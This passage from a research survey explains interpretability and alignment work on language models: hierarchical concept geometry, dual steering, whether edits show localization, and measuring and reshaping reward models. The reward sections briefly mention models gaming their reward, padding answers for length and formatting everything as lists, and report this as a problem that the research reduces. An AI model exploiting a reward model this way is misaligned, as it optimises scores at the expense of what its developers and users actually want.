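The reason is easiest to see if each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, which is close to what the estimator gives. About 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's. If the vectors are shuffled, these words score 0 on the parent's vector, while the others score 1. The child's average score is then about 0.7 instead of 1, so the difference between child and parent points partly away from the parent. For a parent group twice the size of the child, the cosine between that difference and the parent's vector is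 about −0.24. In the real model, the missing words also score close to 1 because they resemble the words in the parent's sample, so the difference stays at a right angle to the parent's vector.

This answers the claim that the results are trivial, but it also shows that the right angles add less evidence than they seem to, because they largely follow from the held-out result and the nesting of the categories. The substantive finding is that words in the same WordNet group share a component that a vector fitted to some of them can detect in the others, while words in nonsense categories share no such component.

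The relation between sibling concepts also supports this. In the real model, concepts that are close in WordNet, such as "mammal" and "bird", have similar vectors. After shuffling, siblings are nearly perpendicular. Sadness and joy fit the same pattern. Park pointed out that Golechha and colleagues had plotted individual joy words without estimating a vector for joy. Using their word lists, Park found a cosine of 0.22 between the two concepts, which is small but ten times what would be expected by chance. This makes sense if both vectors contain a component for emotion in general. The overlap doesn't prevent steering between sadness and joy, because in the theory that is done with the difference between their vectors.

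The polytopes are much less impressive as a discovery, because any set of vectors spans a polytope, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of vectors will almost always form a simplex. Park replied that the contribution was to define vectors with a length, from which the polytopes follow. The theory also predicts, more specifically, that each category's tokens should gather at its corner, but Park acknowledged that in practice they are "slightly dispersed".

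The critics did not change their conclusion. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and the poster by Golechha and colleagues repeats that random data give similar results. Neither mentions the split-data control. Their objection holds for the polytopes and for right angles estimated from complete word lists, but not for the results on held-out words.

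### Hierarchy from word counts

The theory of Choe and colleagues describes what the vectors must look like if steering works cleanly, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such vectors, if it does. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve steering.

Nava and Wyart start from the observation that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. In English Wikipedia, the normalized co-occurrence score for two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Word2vec, a method from the early 2010s, gives words vectors that depend on how often they occur together, so Nava and Wyart can calculate what those vectors should look like by finding the eigenvectors of the table of co-occurrence scores.

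A simplified case with four words shows the idea. Let the score be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the pairs bird–fish and flower–tree, and 0.2 for any animal with any plant. In the order bird, fish, flower, tree, the eigenvectors are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.1 | animals from plants |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | bird from fish |
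| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.5 | flower from tree |

A larger eigenvalue means that the vectors vary more along that pattern, so the broad division comes before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds in any regular tree as long as the scores are positive and fall with distance. They also sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet and found the predicted patterns in word2vec vectors and in Gemma-2B's token vectors. The match was much stronger than for shuffled words and did not depend on whitening. A much weaker match also appeared in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, though the Chicago theorems don't cover those layers.

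Nava and Wyart also repeated the 70% test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve of co-occurrence against distance. The differences between children and parents were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, though the results varied more than Gemma's. So the right angles don't show that a model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart still call the geometry "real and robust" and disagree with the claim that it is trivial. They attribute it to a real regularity in how people use words, and consider any usefulness for steering a by-product. But the proofs apply to word2vec and regular trees, and nobody has yet extended them to the training of a modern language model.

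### A tool built around hierarchy

Whatever its origin, the hierarchy has a practical use in sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's internal vectors into sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for a recognizable concept. Bigger dictionaries reconstruct the vectors more accurately but tend to split a general concept such as "dog" into many narrow ones. Choe and colleagues suggested that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" may overlap too much for sparse autoencoders to separate easily, and that it would be better to look for "animal" and the refinements that narrow it to "mammal" or "bird".

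In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), including Park and Veitch, built a sparse autoencoder that separates general concepts from their refinements. A fairly small main dictionary holds the general concepts, and each entry has its own small dictionary of refinements. The autoencoder uses that second dictionary only when the general concept is active, and selects one refinement from it. For example, it represents a vector about a corgi as "dog" plus "corgi, given that it is a dog". The small dictionaries add very little computation because most of them are unused at any moment.

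Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical sparse autoencoder on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard sparse autoencoder at every size they tested, with 16 or 64 refinements per concept, and they report that its entries were at least as easy to interpret. One general entry responded to marriage, including the Hindi word "shaadi", and had refinements for divorce and engagement.

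This is evidence that a two-level dictionary is useful in a middle layer, but not that the right angles exist there. The training objective doesn't require a refinement to be perpendicular to its parent, and the extra small dictionaries give the tool more capacity than a standard one with the same number of main entries. Muchane and colleagues did add a penalty, inspired by the first geometry paper, that pushes the main entries to be independent. They were unsure whether it made the concepts easier to combine, but it greatly reduced the number of unused entries.

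## Changing and explaining model behavior: steering, editing and reward models

In its early steering tests, the group counted a vector as successful if it changed the logit for the intended word pair and left unrelated logits unchanged. In the 2026 ICML paper, Park and colleagues argue that this test is too weak. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the odds between two tokens can be exactly as intended while most of the probability goes to a third token.

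Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.5, "mother" 0.1 and "friend" 0.4. Steering from male to female should swap the first two numbers and leave the third unchanged, giving 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A method that also affects unrelated words might give 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7 instead. "Mother" is five times as likely as "father" in both cases, so a test based on their ratio would score them the same, even though in the second case the model would write "friend" 70% of the time.

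### Distance between predictions

Park and colleagues therefore compare whole probability distributions, using the KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

which is zero when they are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. To isolate off-target changes, merge "father" and "mother" into a single item, "parent". The model starts with 0.6 on "parent" and 0.4 on "friend". Ideal steering keeps these numbers, so its off-target divergence is zero. Leaky steering changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, and the divergence is

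0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

For softmax distributions, the divergence has a convenient form. Let A(λ) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator, log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)). Then

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ),

where φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] is the average of all the token vectors, each weighted by the probability that the model currently gives it. Park and colleagues call φ(λ) the dual coordinate. As long as no two context vectors produce the same predictions, λ and φ(λ) are two ways of labeling the same distribution, much as a point on a map can have two sets of coordinates.

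A straight line in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, so the meaning of a midpoint can depend on which set is used. Park and colleagues took the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Halfway between the two context vectors λ, the model strongly favored a picture of a black-and-white dog, which suits both captions. Halfway between the two dual coordinates φ, it divided its probability between black dogs and white dogs. Averaging λ therefore behaves roughly like "and", and averaging φ like "or".

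### Where to add the probe

The usual way to steer with a linear probe β is to add a multiple of it to the context vector, giving λ + tβ. Park and colleagues object that this adds two different types of object. A probe acts *on* context vectors, through the dot product β·λ, so it belongs with the token vectors. The recoding argument from the first geometry paper makes the problem concrete. When someone recodes the vectors without changing the model's output, the probe has to change in the same way as the token vectors to keep giving the same readings, while the context vectors change differently. The sum λ + tβ then produces different text depending on an arbitrary choice of coding. The dual coordinate φ is an average of token vectors, so it changes in the same way as β, and the two can be added safely. Dual steering does this:

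φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Small vectors show the difference. Let "father" be (0, 0), "mother" (1, 0) and "friend" (0.89, 1). The probe for "mother" against "father" is the difference between their vectors, (1, 0). With the starting probabilities, φ is

0.5(0, 0) + 0.1(1, 0) + 0.4(0.89, 1) = (0.456, 0.4).

Adding 0.4β gives (0.856, 0.4). The only probabilities with that average are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, which is the ideal result. Adding "mother" minus "father" in the dual coordinate moves probability from "father" to "mother".

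Adding tβ to λ instead raises the score of "mother" by t, but it also raises the score of "friend" by 0.89t, because the vector for "friend" happens to point partly in the same direction. Reaching odds of five to one requires t ≈ 3.22, which gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.7, the leaky result. Dual steering reaches the same odds by moving the context vector from (−1.61, 1.21) to (1.61, −0.05). The drop in the second entry cancels the gain for "friend".

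### The theorem

The theorem covers steering to a chosen probe reading c, and it has two parts. The first part is that if a context vector λ̂ minimizes the divergence D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) from the starting distribution among all λ with β·λ = c, then φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t. At the minimum, a small move that keeps the probe reading fixed cannot reduce the divergence, so φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀) has a dot product of zero with every direction perpendicular to β and must be a multiple of β.

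The second part says that λ̂ also changes off-target behavior as little as possible, and it needs two stronger assumptions:

- The probe gives the concept's probability correctly for every context vector, so P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where σ converts a logit back into a probability.
- Every counterfactual pair splits its probability in the same proportion. If "mother" gets five times as much as "father", "aunt" must get five times as much as "uncle".

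The total divergence then separates into two pieces:

D(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m·D(concept) + D(off-target),

where m is the probability that all the counterfactual pairs had together before steering. Fixing the probe reading fixes the concept's probability, so m·D(concept) is the same for every candidate, and the candidate with the smallest total must have the smallest off-target divergence. In the example m is 0.6, and the total is about 0.64 nats for ideal steering and 0.84 for leaky steering. The difference is the 0.19 nats from before, apart from rounding.

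Ordinary steering corresponds to minimizing the divergence in the opposite order, D(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀), when the probe reads φ instead of λ. Here m is the probability of the pairs after steering, so steering can reduce the total by taking probability away from them. This explains why ordinary steering tends to leak towards words such as "friend".

### The algorithm

A small change Δλ in the context vector changes φ by about Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. To move φ along β without calculating λ from φ directly, one can solve a linear system for Δλ, take a small step, recompute the covariance and repeat.

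The group's earlier formula for a steering vector used an inverse covariance that counted every token equally. The new formula also uses an inverse covariance but weights each token by its current probability, so no single steering vector for a concept works in every context.

The method runs into trouble when the model is confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have any real probability, the covariance contains almost nothing about the direction from "father" to "mother", and the system may have no solution. Geometrically, φ always lies in the polytope spanned by the token vectors, and here it has reached a wall. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix:

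(Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β.

They then take a step of fixed length along v. Near a wall, the extra term αI first spreads the probability over more tokens, which gives "mother" enough probability for the method to work. It also brings back a little dependence on how the vectors are coded, since αI does not change with the coding. In the experiments, α was 0.005. Gemma-3-4B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so they used only the 20,000 most likely at each step and solved the system approximately. This still takes far more computation than adding one fixed vector.

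### Tests on text and images

For the text experiments, Park and colleagues ran Gemma-3-4B on 10,000 passages of web text. They compiled more than 300 token pairs for changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" and English to French, and kept contexts in which the model assigned high probability to words from one side of a pair. In MetaCLIP-2, a caption supplies the context vector and images take the place of tokens. The images were either photographs or generated pictures of colored shapes. A photo of a cat with a bicycle forms a pair with a photo of a dog with a bicycle, while a photo of a cat and a dog together counts as neutral.

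They made two probes for each concept by averaging the vectors of contexts on each side and taking the difference, once with λ and once with φ. They then steered along both probes in both ways and measured off-target change by three methods. Applied to the "father" example, these give:

| Measure | Ideal steering | Leaky steering |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the counterfactual pairs (0.6 at the start) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
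| Off-target KL divergence | 0 | 0.19 |
| Weighted change in off-target rankings | 0 | 0.5 |

The last measure compares 1/rank before and after steering, so a change at first place counts much more than a change at fiftieth. In the example, "friend" overtakes "parent".

Both methods could raise the target concept's probability almost to 1, but dual steering generally did better on off-target measures. For a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs gave much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Ordinary steering of a caption from cat to dog temporarily made a photo with both animals the best match.

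Dual steering's advantage depends on the probe. The main plots use the difference between φ averages, which the group argues shouldn't be added to λ. With the difference between λ averages, which is closer to what practitioners usually add, ordinary steering often kept the pairs' total probability steady and did well on KL divergence too. Ordinary steering with this probe works best when nearly all the probability starts on counterfactual pairs and the probe favors every word in them over neutral words. Even then it could reorder the off-target tokens, so Park and colleagues still consider dual steering safer.

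The theorem also assumes that the probe reading determines the probability of the target concept, which did not hold in the experiments. At the same reading, steered vectors usually gave the concept a lower probability than vectors from real text did. Dual steering still preserved off-target concepts better, but the theorem no longer guarantees that its result is the best possible. Like the group's earlier theory, the experiments cover only the vector that enters the final softmax, and nobody has yet worked out the corresponding geometry for earlier layers.

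### Does a successful edit show where a behavior is stored?

Researchers who edit earlier layers must first choose a part of the model to change. If the edit works, they often take this as evidence that the model stores the behavior there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned this practice, pointing out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or even the best one. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built an example in which the evidence looks very strong but is misleading.

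They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads, the small components that carry information between positions in a text. Following an existing method, inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones on 817 questions that people often get wrong. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added to each a vector pointing from false answers towards true ones. For comparison, they made the same edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The score was the product of truthfulness and informativeness, so a model could not do well by refusing to answer. Editing the selected heads produced much better scores than editing the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

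But the same measurements had determined both which heads to edit and how. A head with an inaccurate probe also gets a poor edit vector, so editing it might fail for that reason alone. Wang and Veitch wanted to compare the best edit at each location, which they found by training the model to prefer true answers to false ones while allowing the edit to act only through the chosen heads. The edit's strength could vary with the head's current activity.

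With these better edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as an edit trained across all the heads, and so did many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that each did as well as the full edit, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If editing any one of five different heads can control truthfulness, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is stored there.

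The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only rates fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they don't regard this as established. The study covers one small model and one behavior, so it doesn't show that behaviors are never localized, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit isn't sufficient evidence of localization. A case for localization should at least compare the best edits at the proposed location with the best edits elsewhere.

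### What does a reward model reward?

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the language model may learn to pad its answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all list Chicago affiliations, presents a way to measure how much a trait such as length affects a reward model's scores.

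The obvious method is to compare the average scores of long and short answers. But long answers may also be more careful or better formatted, so the comparison mixes several effects. As in Veitch's 2021 work on counterfactual invariance, the question concerns what would happen if one attribute changed alone. Write R for the reward, X for the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) for two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they have the attribute. The target is the average treatment effect,

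E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

A language model can produce the missing version by rewriting the answer, but it tends to change other things as well. Reber and colleagues give an example in which the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. A review full of typos begins with "It" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with "Great" and, without being asked, corrects the typos, which raises the score to −5.6. Comparing the two reviews suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the typos caused the difference.

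RATE adds a second rewrite that restores the original attribute. This version begins with "It" again but has no typos, and it also scores −5.6. Comparing the two *rewrites* gives an effect of zero, because rewriting removed the typos from both.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the correct effect on average under two assumptions. First, unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the rewriter can't correct more typos when it adds a vowel than when it removes one. Second, the reward must be a sum of two parts, one for the unintended changes and one for everything else. If typos lowered the score more in positive reviews than in negative ones, the second assumption would fail and the estimated effect of sentiment could be wrong. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions that show the method can work, and don't claim that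 they always hold.

In the full experiment, they added more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. The simple comparison and the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative, while RATE stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, where the effect should be small. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the simple comparison changed sharply and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, but RATE remained steady.

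For reward models that were among the leaders at the time, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of how people measured it. The company NCSOFT designed one model to remove that bias from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, it improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

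These conclusions depend on the quality of the rewrites, for which there is no objective test. Some attributes don't suit the method at all. When GPT-4o had to add a sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes and then reverse that sentiment, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". RATE measures only the reward model, so it doesn't show how strongly a language model trained on those rewards would acquire the same preferences.

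### Designing better rewards

Veitch has also worked on how to build rewards. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) lists him under both the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, and most of his coauthors were at Google. The paper replaces the raw reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of an answer that is already good enough. This flattens the reward above that level. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has 99.9%. With a standard training setup, raw rewards multiply the odds of the better answer by about 10, but transformed rewards multiply them by only 1.01. Adding transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness also favors answers that are good in both respects, because being very helpful can't easily make up for being harmful. In experiments with Google's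 PaLM 2, the change improved results and reduced tricks such as formatting everything as a list.

In *Chasing the Tail*, a collaboration between the University of Chicago, Scale AI and UCLA, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to make the reward more accurate at the top of the scale instead of flattening it. They show mathematically that when training pushes hard for high rewards, errors in scoring the best answers do the most damage. To reduce these errors, they have a language model compare excellent answers and use the differences to refine a grading checklist. On medical questions, a model trained with the refined checklists beat a stronger reference model 34.4% of the time, up from 21.7% with the initial ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists and judged these comparisons, but scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. Even with the refined checklists, the reward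 agreed with the judge on only 47.9% of pairs of high-quality answers, counting ties as errors.
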